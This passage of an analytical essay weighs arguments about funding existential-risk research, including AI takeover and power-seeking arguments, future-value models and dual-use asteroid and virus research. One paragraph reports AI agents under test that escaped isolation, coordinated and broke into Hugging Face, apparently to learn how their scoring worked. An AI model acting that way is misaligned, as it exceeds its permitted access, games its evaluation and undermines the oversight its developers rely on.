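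### How far the asteroid analogy goes

Asteroid detection seems a respectable cause because scientists can measure the danger, even though it is small. Other dangers may be much larger, but the evidence about them is of a different kind.

| Danger | Past frequency | Near misses and smaller cases | Models | Mostly judgement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large asteroids | Record of past impacts, nearly complete count of objects | Smaller impacts, such as Siberia in 1908 | Orbits, very accurate | Whether an impact would end humanity |
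| Nuclear war | No war between nuclear powers has gone nuclear | Crises and false alarms | Smoke, climate and harvests | Whether leaders would launch |
| Engineered pandemics | Natural pandemics only | Laboratory leaks and small attacks | Spread of disease | Who could make a worse virus and would release it |
| AI taking control | None | Unauthorised actions by AI agents | Simple mathematical models, disputed | Nearly every step |

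The absence of nuclear war so far is weaker evidence of low risk than it looks. The Soviet Union tested its first bomb in 1949, and no nuclear war has followed in the 77 years since. The chance of getting through those years without one would be 93 per cent if the yearly risk were 0.1 per cent, and still 46 per cent if it were 1 per cent. Over a century, however, the chance of at least one nuclear war would be about 10 per cent at the lower yearly risk and 63 per cent at the higher.

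Near misses add some evidence, but people can read them in opposite ways. In 1983 a Soviet warning system reported incoming American missiles, and the officer on duty, Stanislav Petrov, correctly judged the report a false alarm. The episode shows how a war could start by accident. It also shows a safeguard working, although nobody knows how many other officers would have made the same judgement.

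Scientists can estimate how an engineered virus with given properties would spread, but they have much less evidence about how many people could build one and would want to release it. The estimates of extinction risk from pandemics that Greaves and MacAskill reviewed differ by a factor of 12,000, mainly because they come from different methods.

The asteroid example is therefore a good reason to look for rare dangers, but it doesn't show how likely other dangers are. It also doesn't show that research on them will be as successful, since nobody can survey future decisions to launch a missile the way astronomers survey asteroids.

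### Whether estimates for AI are any use

In 2024 Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, argued that estimates of existential risk from AI are too unreliable to guide policy. No past event is similar enough to AI destroying or disempowering humanity for forecasters to estimate the risk from past cases, as insurers do, and nobody has a well-tested theory of AI from which to calculate it. That leaves personal judgement. Judgement about events this rare is almost impossible to check, because even a long record of forecasts would not distinguish someone who is right to say 1 per cent from someone who should have said 0.01 per cent.

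Surveys give some support to this complaint. In late 2023 AI Impacts surveyed 2,778 AI researchers. One group gave a median estimate of 5 per cent for AI causing human extinction or a similarly severe and permanent loss of power. Another group was asked about this happening because humans could not control AI, and their median was 10 per cent, even though a narrower outcome can't be more likely than the broader one that includes it. In the forecasting tournament that Clancy used, the median AI expert gave a 3 per cent chance of extinction from AI by 2100, and the median superforecaster gave 0.38 per cent. Months of discussion did little to narrow the gap. Both exercises predate the AI agents of 2026, so they are also out of date.

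A government that refuses to estimate the risk still has to set a budget. If, on cost-benefit grounds, it rejects Shulman and Thornley's proposal to spend $10 billion on AI safety, it is in effect judging, perhaps correctly, that the money would lower the risk of a global catastrophe this decade by less than about 1 in 65,000.

Narayanan and Kapoor prefer policies that would be worthwhile even if the existential risk were negligible. This preference still allows a good deal of research, such as work on making AI systems more secure, but it fits less well with expensive policies that only a high estimate could justify. Unreliable estimates are therefore a good reason to use a range instead of a single figure and to find out which decisions change within it, but not a reason to treat the risk as zero.

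### Whether AI would seek power

When there are no past frequencies to go on, an estimate of a catastrophe's probability depends heavily on how plausible its mechanism is. One of the main arguments for existential risk from AI is that power is useful for almost any goal, so a system with badly chosen goals might gather resources, stop people from switching it off and permanently disempower humanity. Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, argues that the leading defences of this idea don't establish a version strong enough to support the argument.

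An agent may not seek power even when power would help it achieve its goals, because agents usually have several goals that limit one another. Thorstad would find more money useful, but he would not rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people and the law. Seeking some power is also very different from seeking enough to end human control for good. Most people seek some power, but very few try to rule the world.

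One reason to expect worse from AI is that developers often fail to give systems the goals they intend. For example, an agent trained to open chests with keys also learned to pursue the keys themselves, and when keys were plentiful, it collected them and ignored the chests. Thorstad accepts that such errors will continue, but he thinks no known case comes close to giving a system a goal it would disempower humanity to achieve. He also thinks language models understand human values much better than these simple agents did. When he asked GPT-4o whether it would give everyone tumours to cure cancer faster, it refused, giving the correct moral reasons.

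Alexander Turner and colleagues tried to support the argument mathematically in 2021. Suppose a program can either shut down, which leads to one permanent state, or enter a room from which it can reach two other states. If each of the three states is equally likely to have the highest reward, the program will avoid shutdown two times out of three. Their theorem extends this counting to show that keeping more options open is better for most ways of assigning rewards to states.

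Thorstad responds by replacing the shutdown state with Dreamland, a large network of harmless states that the program can never leave, where it does nothing but count sheep. By the same counting argument, most programs should now choose Dreamland, which would give developers an easy solution. If an intelligent program would instead realise that all the states in Dreamland are much the same, we can learn little about its choice by counting states, which undermines the original argument too. The counting argument also leaves out how a system gets its values. There are many more ways to harm an old lady than to help her across the street, but that doesn't make a well-brought-up person likely to harm her.

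This seriously challenges the mechanism and is a reason to distrust high estimates that rest on it. It doesn't show that the risk is low, because the risk could be high even if the leading arguments for it fail. GPT-4o's answer is also weak evidence, because a model can give the right answer in a conversation and act differently during a long task.

That last point became more pressing in July 2026, when AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, reported in August that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 of them joined the attack. They seem to have been trying mainly to find out how the test's scoring worked.

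This is evidence that AI agents can gain unauthorised access as a means to a narrow goal, which is one part of the mechanism. To estimate the probability of a catastrophe, we would also need to know how often agents behave like this, how often people fail to stop them, and how often such a failure could grow into a permanent loss of control. Researchers can measure the first of these in tests, but nobody has data on the last.

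### A test of credibility

A workable test can't require a record of past catastrophes, because it would then exclude every danger from new technology. It also can't let a high enough death toll make up for any lack of evidence, because the mugger would pass. Shue's requirement of an understood mechanism is a good start, but a funder would need to ask for more:

- **The steps from cause to catastrophe, with the evidence for each.** For asteroids, the weakest step is from a large impact to extinction. For AI, it is from unauthorised behaviour to a permanent loss of control. Stating the weakest step also shows where research is most needed.
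- **A range of estimates from people who disagree.** The funder should check whether the project is still worthwhile near the low end, and how much of the disagreement comes from the definition of the catastrophe.
- **Separate probabilities for the catastrophe, the joint effort and the grant.** An alarming figure for the first should not stand in for the other two.
- **A result that would lower the estimate.** The asteroid surveys could find that nothing was on course to hit us, and they did. If supporters would treat every possible result as a reason for more funding, the research can't tell us whether the danger is real.
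- **A reason to expect the project to do more good than harm.** When the chance of success is tiny, a small chance of making things worse can cancel the benefit.

The amount of evidence needed should depend on what the money is for. A funder can reasonably pay $10 million to test a doubtful mechanism, because the study may show there is nothing to worry about. Jones's model can justify spending several per cent of GDP every year, but a government should want much better evidence before spending that much.

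## Whether future people and later risks change the value of prevention

Thorstad argues in *High risk, low reward* (2023) that a high risk of extinction often weakens the longtermist case for prevention, even though the likelihood of a catastrophe seems a good reason to spend more on preventing it. If humanity faces a high risk of extinction in every century, surviving this one is worth less, because something else will probably cause extinction soon afterwards.

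### When the risk never falls

Thorstad (2022), in *Existential risk pessimism and the time of perils*, credits the basic model to Toby Ord and Thomas Adamczewski. Suppose each century that humanity survives is worth *v*, every century carries the same extinction risk *r*, and nothing of value happens after extinction. We get the value of this century only if we survive it, the value of the next only if we survive both, and so on:

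expected future = *v*(1 − *r*) + *v*(1 − *r*)² + *v*(1 − *r*)³ + … = *v*(1 − *r*) / *r*

The future is worth 4*v* if the risk is 20 per cent a century, and 999*v* if it is 0.1 per cent.

Now suppose a project cuts this century's risk by a fraction *f* and leaves later risks alone. People who survive this century get *v*, plus the same expected future as before, which together come to *v*/*r*. The project raises the chance of surviving by *f* × *r*, so it is worth:

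*f* × *r* × *v*/*r* = *f* × *v*

Halving this century's risk is worth the same whether the risk is high or low. If the risk is 20 per cent, surviving the century is worth 5*v*, and halving the risk raises the chance of survival by 10 percentage points, which is worth 0.5*v*. If the risk is 2 per cent, surviving is worth 50*v*, but halving the risk adds only 1 point, which is also worth 0.5*v*. Removing a 20 per cent risk entirely raises the value of the future from 4*v* to 5*v*, a gain of *v*. No project that affects only this century's risk can be worth more than that, however many people the universe could hold.

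Someone might object that halving a large risk is harder than halving a small one, so we should compare cuts of equal size. By that comparison, reducing a high risk is worth less than reducing a low one. A cut of one percentage point is worth 0.5*v* when the risk is 2 per cent and only 0.05*v* when it is 20 per cent.

If each century contains 10 billion lives, removing 1 per cent of this century's risk is still worth 100 million lives. Thorstad disputes the claim that prevention has astronomical value, but he accepts that some projects may be so cost-effective that their benefits to people now alive justify them.

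Longtermists could reply that later centuries will be better or more populous than this one. If the value of a century grows in proportion to the time elapsed, cutting a 20 per cent risk by a tenth is worth 0.5*v* instead of 0.1*v*. If it grows with the cube of the time elapsed, as it might if people settled space in every direction at a steady speed, the same cut is worth 60.5*v*. But cutting a 0.2 per cent risk by a tenth would then be worth about 75 million *v*, so growth makes a high risk more damaging to the case for prevention. Exponential growth would defeat the argument that high risk weakens that case, because at a risk of 20 per cent the expected value of the future becomes infinite once value grows by 25 per cent a century. Thorstad thinks no such growth could last. At 2.1 per cent a year, income per person would pass 10<sup>100</sup> dollars within 110 centuries.

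A project might also reduce the risk in later centuries. Cutting a 20 per cent risk by a tenth in *every* century is worth about 0.56*v*, more than five times as much as doing so once. Research has some advantage here because knowledge of how to make a vaccine can outlast a stockpile of it. But even cutting the risk by 90 per cent in every century would be worth only 45*v*.

### When the danger passes

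The result is very different if the risk is high now but will soon fall. The astronomer Carl Sagan called such a period the "time of perils", when a civilisation has discovered how to destroy itself but has not yet learned to control that power. If it survives, it may last for a very long time.

If the risk is 20 per cent this century and 0.01 per cent in every later one, people who survive this century can expect about 10,000*v*. Halving this century's risk raises the chance of survival by 10 percentage points, so it is worth about 1,000*v*, compared with 0.5*v* if the risk stays at 20 per cent in every later century.

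But the danger has to pass quickly. The table gives the value of cutting this century's risk by a tenth, from 20 to 18 per cent. The first column applies Thorstad's formula to a perilous period of one century, and the other columns give his own figures.

| Risk per century afterwards | Danger lasts 1 century | 2 centuries | 10 centuries | 20 centuries | 50 centuries |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 2*v* | 1.6*v* | 0.4*v* | 0.1*v* | 0.1*v* |
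| 0.1% | 20*v* | 16*v* | 2.8*v* | 0.4*v* | 0.1*v* |
| 0.01% | 200*v* | 160*v* | 26.9*v* | 3*v* | 0.1*v* |

Thorstad compares two people who each have a 20 per cent chance of dying every day. The first will be safe after the weekend, so it makes sense to spend heavily on surviving it. The second will be safe only after a year and will almost certainly die first, so it makes more sense to enjoy the time left.

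The restricted estimate of 10<sup>14</sup> future lives, which Greaves and MacAskill treat as cautious, is less cautious than it looks because it assumes that humanity lasts about 10,000 centuries. That is roughly how long we could expect humanity to last if the risk of extinction were 0.01 per cent per century. Anyone who uses the estimate and also thinks the risk is high today is assuming that it will fall.

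### Whether it will pass

Human beings have existed for around 3,000 centuries, so the natural risk of extinction must have been low for most of that time. If the risk is now 20 per cent, it has risen greatly and might change as much again. But technology caused the rise, and future technology will probably be more powerful than ours. For the total risk to fall to 0.01 per cent, which is Ord's estimate for natural risk alone, technology would have to add almost nothing.

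Thorstad examines three reasons to expect such a fall and finds all of them inconclusive:

- **Growing wisdom.** Ord hopes that humanity will acquire virtues such as patience and unity. Thorstad replies that several countries already contain at least 5 per cent of the world's people. Uniting the world would multiply the number of people such a government cares about by at most 20, while the risk has to fall by a factor of 2,000. Nor would most voters support a government much more patient than they are.
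- **Growing wealth.** Leopold Aschenbrenner argued in 2020 that as people get richer, extra consumption matters less to them and survival matters more, so a society that allocates its resources well will spend more and more on safety. In his model, the risk rises and then falls towards zero. Thorstad objects that the model makes consumption the source of the risk, when the main fears concern technology. Countries also underspend on safety because most of the benefit goes to foreigners and future people.
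- **Settling space.** An asteroid is very unlikely to hit two planets in quick succession. But Ord puts natural risks at only 1 in 10,000 this century, out of a total of 1 in 6. It is hard to see how a colony on Mars would stop an AI system that had already taken over the Earth.

Thorstad leaves out a fourth reason, that AI might end the danger by putting civilisation under a single authority able to manage all the other risks. The omission is serious because AI accounts for more than half of the risk in Ord's estimates. If most of the danger comes from a single transition to advanced AI, that danger might pass within a century. However, an authority powerful enough to manage the other risks could also become the permanent tyranny that longtermists want to prevent.

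The longtermist case can hold even if the danger is unlikely to pass. If there is a 10 per cent chance that the risk falls to 0.01 per cent after this century, halving today's risk is worth about 100*v* in expectation. This possibility adds at least *v* unless its probability is below 1 in 1,000. Thorstad's objections are good reasons to doubt that the danger will pass soon, but they don't seem strong enough to justify odds that low. They do show that the astronomical figures depend on this one forecast.

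The forecast also affects which research a funder should choose. If the risk will fall anyway, the priority is to survive until it does. If it will fall only when people find a way to control dangerous technology, research that would permanently lower the risk has a much stronger claim to funding than research that would only help us survive the next few decades.

### Correcting the published sums

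In *Three mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk*, Thorstad (2023) applies similar reasoning to well-known estimates. Bostrom valued a 1-in-100-million cut in risk at 100 million lives by assuming that humanity would last another billion years if it escaped the catastrophe. To have even a 1-in-100-million chance of lasting that long, humanity would need a risk of less than about 2 in a million per century, roughly 100,000 times lower than 20 per cent. If the risk instead stays at 20 per cent per century, and each century has the billion lives that Bostrom assumes, the same cut made this century is worth 50 lives.

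A second mistake is to value work on one danger while ignoring the others. Humanity could survive a pandemic and still die out in a nuclear war. Millett and Snyder-Beattie, whose pandemic estimates Greaves and MacAskill used, also calculated the cost-effectiveness of a $250 billion programme to cut biological risk by 1 per cent. By one of their three methods, it costs $18 to $50 per year of life saved. Thorstad gets $7,100 to $20,000 if the total risk from all dangers is 20 per cent a century, and $35,000 to $100,000 if the programme also reduces biological risk only in this century. He puts the figure for the best global health charities at around $100. The programme could still pass a US government cost-benefit test that values a year of healthy life at $100,000, but it would be a poor choice for a foundation.

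The third mistake is to assume that humanity will have as many children as the planet can support. Women had more than 5 children on average in 1965 and now have about 2.3, and in most rich countries the figure has been below 2 for decades. Thorstad cites a projection by Michael Geruso and Dean Spears in which the average settles at 1.66. In that case, only 20 to 30 billion more people would ever be born, even without a catastrophe.

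Thorstad considers two ways the decline might reverse. Groups with large families could become a growing share of the population, or technology could make raising children easier. He replies that birth rates are also falling in those groups, and that washing machines and disposable diapers did not stop the decline. This is a good reason to doubt that the population will soon approach the planet's limits. It is weaker evidence about the *expected* number of future people, since a 1 per cent chance of 10<sup>14</sup> lives adds a trillion expected lives, over 30 times the projection.

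Even under very optimistic assumptions about space settlement, the value of preventing extinction depends on how fast populations grow. In a model by Tarsney, people spread across the galaxy at a tenth of the speed of light, and work to prevent extinction does more good than global health spending if the risk of extinction is below about 1.3 per cent a century. Thorstad assumes instead that each new colony takes a thousand years to grow before its people move on, and the risk then has to be below about 0.15 per cent a century.

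### Whether survivors would recover

Parfit's claim that extinction is far worse than a war that kills 99 per cent of people depends on the survivors' descendants making up the numbers. Alexandrie and Eden (2023), in *Is Existential Risk Mitigation Uniquely Cost-Effective?*, point out that this is a prediction about how many children people will have. They compare disasters with a ratio:

long-term value ratio = share of all present and future lives lost / share of present lives lost

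They assume that governments, which care mainly about present lives, already divide their spending so that another dollar would do equal good against any danger. A longtermist with a small budget should then choose the danger with the highest ratio of the share of future lives lost to the share of present lives lost. Extinction has a ratio of 1 because both shares are 100 per cent. A disaster that kills half the population has a ratio near 0 if numbers soon recover, and 1 if every later generation is half as large as it would have been.

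Economists and demographers have three main accounts of what would happen:

- **Natural resources limit the population.** After a disaster, each survivor has more land. People get richer and have more children until numbers recover. This is the model of Thomas Malthus, and it supports Parfit. Few economists think it explains modern birth rates, though it might apply again if the population grew enough.
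- **Social norms determine family size.** Survivors have as many children as they would have had anyway, so the population never catches up.
- **Parents weigh children against work and consumption.** Fewer workers means higher wages, so people can afford more children but also lose more income when they take time off to raise them. In Alexandrie and Eden's version of this model, numbers partly recover if the disaster kills less than 13 per cent of the population. Above that, the long-run loss is proportionally larger than the initial one, and the ratio peaks for disasters that kill about 35 per cent. They warn against relying on these exact figures.

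If social norms determine family size, a war that kills 99 per cent of people would also remove 99 per cent of future lives, and extinction would remove only the remaining 1 per cent. Both would be terrible, but the greater difference would be between peace and the war that kills 99 per cent, rather than between that war and extinction, as Parfit argued.

The same can happen when a disaster destroys people and property together. If a nuclear war kills half the population and destroys half of all factories and buildings, each survivor has as much capital as before, so wages stay the same and people have no new economic reason to have larger families. Alexandrie adds that if the disaster also destroys natural resources in the same proportion, none of the three models predicts a recovery.

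Alexandrie and Eden illustrate the point with an ordinary charity. In their example, saving a child with bednets costs about $5,000, and giving the child an average share of the world's capital costs another $40,000. In the third model, the child's descendants would then permanently enlarge the population. With 10<sup>24</sup> future lives, $100 would add 275 billion lives, over 1,000 times as many as Greaves and MacAskill estimate for pandemic work. Alexandrie and Eden do not mention that this is still less than Greaves and MacAskill's figure of a trillion for AI safety. The calculation also combines assumptions that are hard to reconcile. The figure of 10<sup>24</sup> comes mostly from space settlement and digital minds, and in those futures the size of families today would hardly affect the population. Alexandrie and Eden say that nobody should take the result literally.

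Their assumption about governments is also doubtful. If Shulman and Thornley are right that governments badly underspend on catastrophe, some of the cheapest ways to prevent extinction may still be available, and the ratio would understate their value. A post about the paper on the Effective Altruism Forum, also titled *Is Extinction Risk Mitigation Uniquely Cost-Effective?*, objects that money for pandemic preparedness lowers the chance of mild, severe and extinction-level pandemics together, so a funder can't buy protection against just one size of disaster. The difference between working on extinction and working on large disasters may therefore be small in practice.

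### Whether missing people are a loss

In all these sums, a happy life that never happens counts as a loss. That follows from the total view, on which the world is better the more welfare it contains, so adding a happy person improves it. On a person-affecting view, an outcome can be bad only if it is bad for someone, and never existing isn't bad for anyone.

Person-affecting views fit many ordinary judgements. Few people think a couple who decide not to have children have deprived anyone of a happy life. The total view also has a consequence Parfit called repugnant. Suppose 10 billion people each have a welfare of 100, for a total of 1 trillion. Two trillion people with a welfare of 1, whose lives are barely worth living, have a total of 2 trillion, so the total view ranks their world higher.

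But person-affecting views have difficulties too. Parfit described the best-known one. A large change in energy policy affects where people work and whom they meet, so after a century or two it has changed who is born. If a wasteful policy leaves those people poor, with lives only just worth living, it has not made them worse off, because they would never have existed under a better policy. Yet the policy seems wrong. Most people also think it would be wrong to create a child who was certain to live in agony. If that child's suffering counts against creating it, a defender of the person-affecting view has to explain why a happy child's happiness doesn't count in favour of creating it.

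The person-affecting view and the total view agree that killing everyone would be dreadful. *The person-affecting value of existential risk reduction*, a forum post, points out that extinction would mean 7.6 billion premature deaths, based on the population at the time. The two views disagree about voluntary extinction. If everyone freely chose not to have children and the last people died content, there would be little to regret on a strict person-affecting view, but the total view would still count the loss of the whole future.

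The next table applies the assumptions in this section to Greaves and MacAskill's estimate that $1 billion of AI safety work averts 1 per cent of AI catastrophes. The middle column uses their cautious figure of 0.1 per cent for the risk this century, and the last column uses Ord's 10 per cent.

| What counts, and what happens later | Lives saved per $100, AI risk of 0.1% | Lives saved per $100, AI risk of 10% |
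|---|---|---|
| Only the 8 billion people now alive | 0.008 | 0.8 |
| Everyone, but only 30 billion more are ever born | 0.03 | 3 |
| Everyone, 10 billion per century, total risk stays at 20% | 0.05 | 5 |
| Everyone, 10 billion per century, risk falls to 0.01% after this century | 100 | 10,000 |
| Bednets, for comparison | 0.025 | 0.025 |

The first row is an upper limit, since many people now alive will have died of other causes before a catastrophe late in the century. With the cautious figure for AI risk, whether AI safety or bednets is the better choice depends on the ethics, and the two are close unless the danger soon passes. With Ord's figure, AI safety is the better choice in every row. Leaving out future people, or accepting Thorstad's model, therefore removes the astronomical multiples but not necessarily the priority. It also makes the result depend much more on the untested estimate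 of what $1 billion achieves.

Some people hold an intermediate view, on which creating a happy life is good but matters less than saving someone who already exists. If a future life counts for 1 per cent of a present one, the 100 lives in the fourth row become about 1, which is still 40 times better than bednets. So a partial discount doesn't put present people first when the future is very long. Alexandrie and Eden also note that averaging welfare across people, instead of adding it up, may not avoid the total view's conclusions. Tarsney and Teruji Thomas argue that the two methods lead to much the same choices if enough people exist whom our decisions can't affect.

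### Making the future better

Even someone who accepts the total view and expects a long future might not put survival first. In *Introducing Better Futures*, MacAskill (2025) argues that we should also try to make that future better. He and his colleagues at the research organisation Forethought multiply the chance that we avoid an existential catastrophe this century by how good the future will be if we do. *The Basic Case for Better Futures* (Forethought, 2025) sets out this calculation in more detail.

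Suppose the chance of survival is 80 per cent, and the future we can expect if we survive is only 10 per cent as good as the best we could achieve. These figures are close to MacAskill's views. Eliminating the risk would add 20% × 10% = 2 per cent of the best possible value. Making the future ideal, without changing the risk, would add 80% × 90% = 72 per cent, or 36 times as much. Raising the quality of the future from 10 to 12.5 per cent would do as much good as eliminating the risk.

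The multiple of 36 applies to solving each problem completely, but a funder has to decide where the next grant would do more good. If $1 billion removed 1 per cent of the extinction risk, the same sum spent on improving the future would have to close only 1 part in 3,600 of the future's shortfall to do equal good. Nobody knows whether it could, which MacAskill calls the strongest argument against his view. He concludes only that the two kinds of work are comparable in value. His suggestions for improving the future include preventing a small group from seizing power, giving advanced AI good values, and settling in advance who controls resources in space.

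The 10 per cent figure is also very hard to check, because we can't predict the future or describe the ideal it is compared with. MacAskill argues that a future like today but without the worst problems would seem wonderful to most people, yet might still fall far short of what is possible. Someone who thinks such a future is most of the way to the ideal would put its quality at, say, 80 per cent, which would make survival and improvement equally large problems.

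Thorstad's model also poses a problem for MacAskill. If the risk stays at 20 per cent a century, an improvement would last only a few centuries on average. Improving the long-term future therefore also depends on the danger passing. But if MacAskill is right, research on good government or the rights of digital minds might deserve as much longtermist funding as research on preventing catastrophe.

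### What people think about extinction

Most people do not share Parfit's view that extinction is uniquely bad, but their answers depend on how researchers ask the question. The Psychologist reports that Schubert and colleagues first asked 183 Americans about extinction, and that nearly 80 per cent thought it would be bad. They then gave 1,251 members of the British public one of five versions of Parfit's comparison, and ran further studies with Americans and British students.

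In the basic version, participants considered three outcomes: no catastrophe, one that kills 80 per cent of people, and one that kills everyone. Those who saw a greater difference between the second and third than between the first and second counted as finding extinction uniquely bad. More people did so when the species was an animal, when the survivors would have a very good future, when the extinction involved less direct harm, or when they were told to think about the long-term consequences. Schubert and colleagues conclude that people usually focus on the immediate deaths and overlook what would come later.

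*Lay beliefs about the badness, likelihood, and importance of human extinction*, a later set of studies, asked a simpler question, whether it would be good or bad if humans went extinct in the next 100 years:

| Sample | Bad | Neither | Good |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States, first study | 68.6% | 24.9% | 6.5% |
| China | 69.9% | 21.0% | 9.1% |
| United States, second study | 66.1% | 27.1% | 6.8% |

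The 251 people in the second American study also rated how bad extinction would be, from 1 (not bad at all) to 7 (extremely bad), and their average rating was 5.56. So most people in both countries think extinction would be bad, but a sizeable minority do not.

These results do not settle the ethical question. People's answers change a great deal with the wording, and counting them doesn't show which wording brings out better judgement. Prompting people to consider the long term may correct an oversight, or it may push them towards the answer that longtermists prefer. Majorities can also be wrong about ethics, as those that accepted slavery were.

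The answers also mix moral judgements with predictions. Someone might agree with Parfit that future lives matter as much as present ones, but deny that extinction is uniquely bad because they doubt that the surviving 20 per cent would recover. Another person might expect a full recovery but think nothing is lost when people are never born. Both would give the same answer in the survey, but only the first would change it on learning that populations recover.

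## What harm and risk such research may impose

Research meant to prevent a catastrophe can also cause one. A laboratory might release the virus it is studying, or a hostile government might turn a defence into a weapon. Research is called dual-use when someone could use its results to cause the harm it aims to prevent, or another serious harm. Anyone who thinks that research on catastrophe has special priority might conclude that researchers are justified in taking risks for it that would be wrong in research with lower stakes.

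### Turning an asteroid towards Earth

People who can push an asteroid away from Earth may also be able to push a harmless one towards it. Sagan and Ostro (1994), in *Long-Range Consequences of Interplanetary Collisions*, used this to argue against building a defence before astronomers had found anything to defend against. They thought steering an asteroid into Earth would be harder than deflecting one, but not enormously harder. They worried more about tyrants, fanatics and careless technicians than about sensible governments. They doubted that the threat of retaliation would have stopped Hitler, because in 1945 he ordered the destruction of what the German people would need to survive.

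Sagan and Ostro put the chance of a natural impact that would disrupt civilisation at one in a few thousand per century. They could not estimate the chance that deflection technology would be misused, but thought it was probably much higher. Waiting to build a defence would have very little downside, because a survey would probably give decades of warning and later technology should be cheaper and safer. The main exception is comets from the outer solar system, which might come with only a few months' warning. They thought that a defence against these was probably unaffordable, and that it would create even less acceptable dangers.

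The surveys have since strengthened this argument as it applies to large asteroids. Suppose a ready-made defence would stop every impact by an asteroid between 1 and 10 kilometres wide. On Newberry's figures, it would have made people safer in the early 1990s if it added less than a 1-in-5,000 chance per century of an equally bad deliberate impact. The natural risk is now only about 1 in 120,000 per century, so the defence would make people safer today only if it added less risk than that.

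Founders Pledge, which advises donors, replies in *Why we don't worry about asteroid weapons* that the chance of misuse is very low. It points out that an attacker would have to wait for a suitable asteroid and could use it only once. A large impact would also harm the attacker's own side. The asteroid would be slow to arrive and hard to hide, so other countries could push it off course again. Missing Earth is much easier than hitting it because almost every path misses. A group that wanted to kill as many people as possible would have cheaper ways to try.

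This is a good reason to think that few governments would want such a weapon. It is a weaker answer to Sagan and Ostro's fear of irrational leaders, and Founders Pledge concedes that armed forces have sometimes built weapons of mass destruction with little military use. The argument that defenders could push the asteroid away again also assumes that they have the technology, which counts against waiting to develop it. A version of the same report on the Effective Altruism Forum, *Assessing the Risks of Dual-Use SSSB Deflection* ("small solar system body"), adds that terrorists might hijack a real deflection mission. It calls this unlikely too, since a system built to push an asteroid off course might not be able to aim it at anything.

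Detecting asteroids carries much less risk of misuse than learning to deflect them, because detection alone gives no one the ability to move an asteroid. Sagan and Ostro recognised that a full catalogue would still make it easier to find one to misuse. About 100 large Earth-crossing asteroids were known in 1994, and they estimated that only one of these a century would pass close enough to redirect. If nearly all of the estimated 2,000 were catalogued, an attacker might have to wait only a few years. But the attacker would also need the means to move the asteroid, and the catalogue would help everyone else notice if one had left its expected path. Sagan and Ostro supported the survey, so their objection applies to deflection research and not to asteroid research as a whole.

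### Making viruses more dangerous in order to prepare for them

In 2011 a dispute broke out over two teams, led by Ron Fouchier and Yoshihiro Kawaoka, that had altered the H5N1 bird flu virus to spread through the air between mammals. They wanted to know whether H5N1 could start a human pandemic. In *The Consequences of a Lab Escape of a Potential Pandemic Pathogen*, Klotz and Sylvester (2014) call such a virus a potential pandemic pathogen, meaning one that may be highly contagious and highly deadly and is not now present among humans. One infected laboratory worker could start a pandemic, whereas an asteroid defence is dangerous only if someone misuses it or makes a serious mistake with it.

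Estimates of this risk differ enormously. *Gain-of-Function Research* (Selgelid 2016) quotes a summary of two of them. Marc Lipsitch and Thomas Inglesby based theirs on records of past laboratory infections, while Fouchier argued that the special precautions in his own laboratory made a pandemic almost impossible. *Existential Risk and Cost-Effective Biosecurity* (Millett and Snyder-Beattie 2017) reports a third estimate, which the consultancy Gryphon Scientific made later. The last column of the table shows each chance multiplied by the number of deaths.

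| Estimate | Chance of causing a pandemic | Deaths if it happens | Expected deaths per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lipsitch and Inglesby, one laboratory | 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 1,000 a year | 2 million to 1.4 billion | 200 to 1.4 million |
| Gryphon, accidents in the whole United States | 1 in 50,000 to 1 in 1,000 a year | 4 million to 80 million | 80 to 80,000 |
| Fouchier, one laboratory | Once in 33 billion years | 2 million to 1.4 billion (Lipsitch and Inglesby's figures) | Less than 0.1 |

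Lipsitch and Inglesby's published range starts at 2,000 expected deaths, which fits their higher probability, but their lower probability gives 200. Gryphon's death tolls are for ordinary influenza viruses, so they may be too low for enhanced ones. Millett and Snyder-Beattie multiply Gryphon's probabilities by eight to include deliberate misuse and research in other countries, which gives a worldwide risk of 0.016 to 0.8 per cent a year.

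Fouchier's figure of one pandemic in 33 billion years is hard to accept because an error in his calculation is far more likely than that. Suppose there is a 1-in-1,000 chance that he is wrong and that Lipsitch and Inglesby's lowest probability is right. The risk is then at least 1 in 10 million a year, about 3,000 times his figure.

Between 2004 and 2010, US laboratories filed 639 reports of possible releases of dangerous agents. According to *Containing the accidental laboratory escape of potential pandemic influenza viruses*, 11 involved infections, none of which killed anyone or spread further. But other laboratory infections have spread. *Modeling the effects of routine screening for accidental lab-acquired infections* (2026) lists a smallpox outbreak in Birmingham, England, in the 1970s and three SARS outbreaks in Asia in 2003 and 2004. It also states that small yearly risks add up.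 In 2017, 14 laboratories were working on bird flu viruses modified to spread between mammals. If each carried the yearly risk that Lipsitch and Inglesby estimated, the chance that at least one would cause a pandemic within ten years was between 1.4 and 13 per cent.

The benefits are just as uncertain. In 2012 Anthony Fauci, who then ran the US institute for infectious diseases, wrote that they outweighed the risks because a pandemic was more likely to start in nature and scientists needed to stay ahead of it. Wain-Hobson (2026), in *The Fauci factor*, an essay for the campaign group Biosafety Now, replies that nobody had weighed the risks against the benefits beforehand and that the work could not predict the next pandemic. The next pandemic was caused by a coronavirus, not H5N1. The research could still have been worthwhile, since preparing for one danger can be useful even if another comes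 first, but its supporters need better evidence of its benefits than the importance of their aim.

Suppose natural influenza pandemics have a 1-in-100 chance each year of killing 10 million people, an average of 100,000 deaths a year. If each of the 14 laboratories causes 200 expected deaths a year, together they cause 2,800, and their research has to reduce the natural toll by 2.8 per cent to prevent as many deaths as it causes. At 2,000 expected deaths each, it has to reduce the toll by 28 per cent. Above about 7,000 each, the research would do more harm than good even if it prevented every natural influenza pandemic.

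Even if an experiment's benefits offset its risks, it is not justified if safer research could achieve the same thing. In *Ethical Alternatives to Experiments with Novel Potential Pandemic Pathogens*, Lipsitch and Galvani (2014) draw this condition from the Nuremberg Code, the statement of research ethics that followed the trials of Nazi doctors. They interpret the Code as permitting an experiment that endangers life only if its humanitarian benefits sufficiently offset the risk and could not be obtained more safely. The Code was written to protect people who take part in experiments, and it requires their consent. A laboratory that risks a pandemic endangers billions of people who have not consented, so it would be odd to hold it to a lower standard.

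### The American ban

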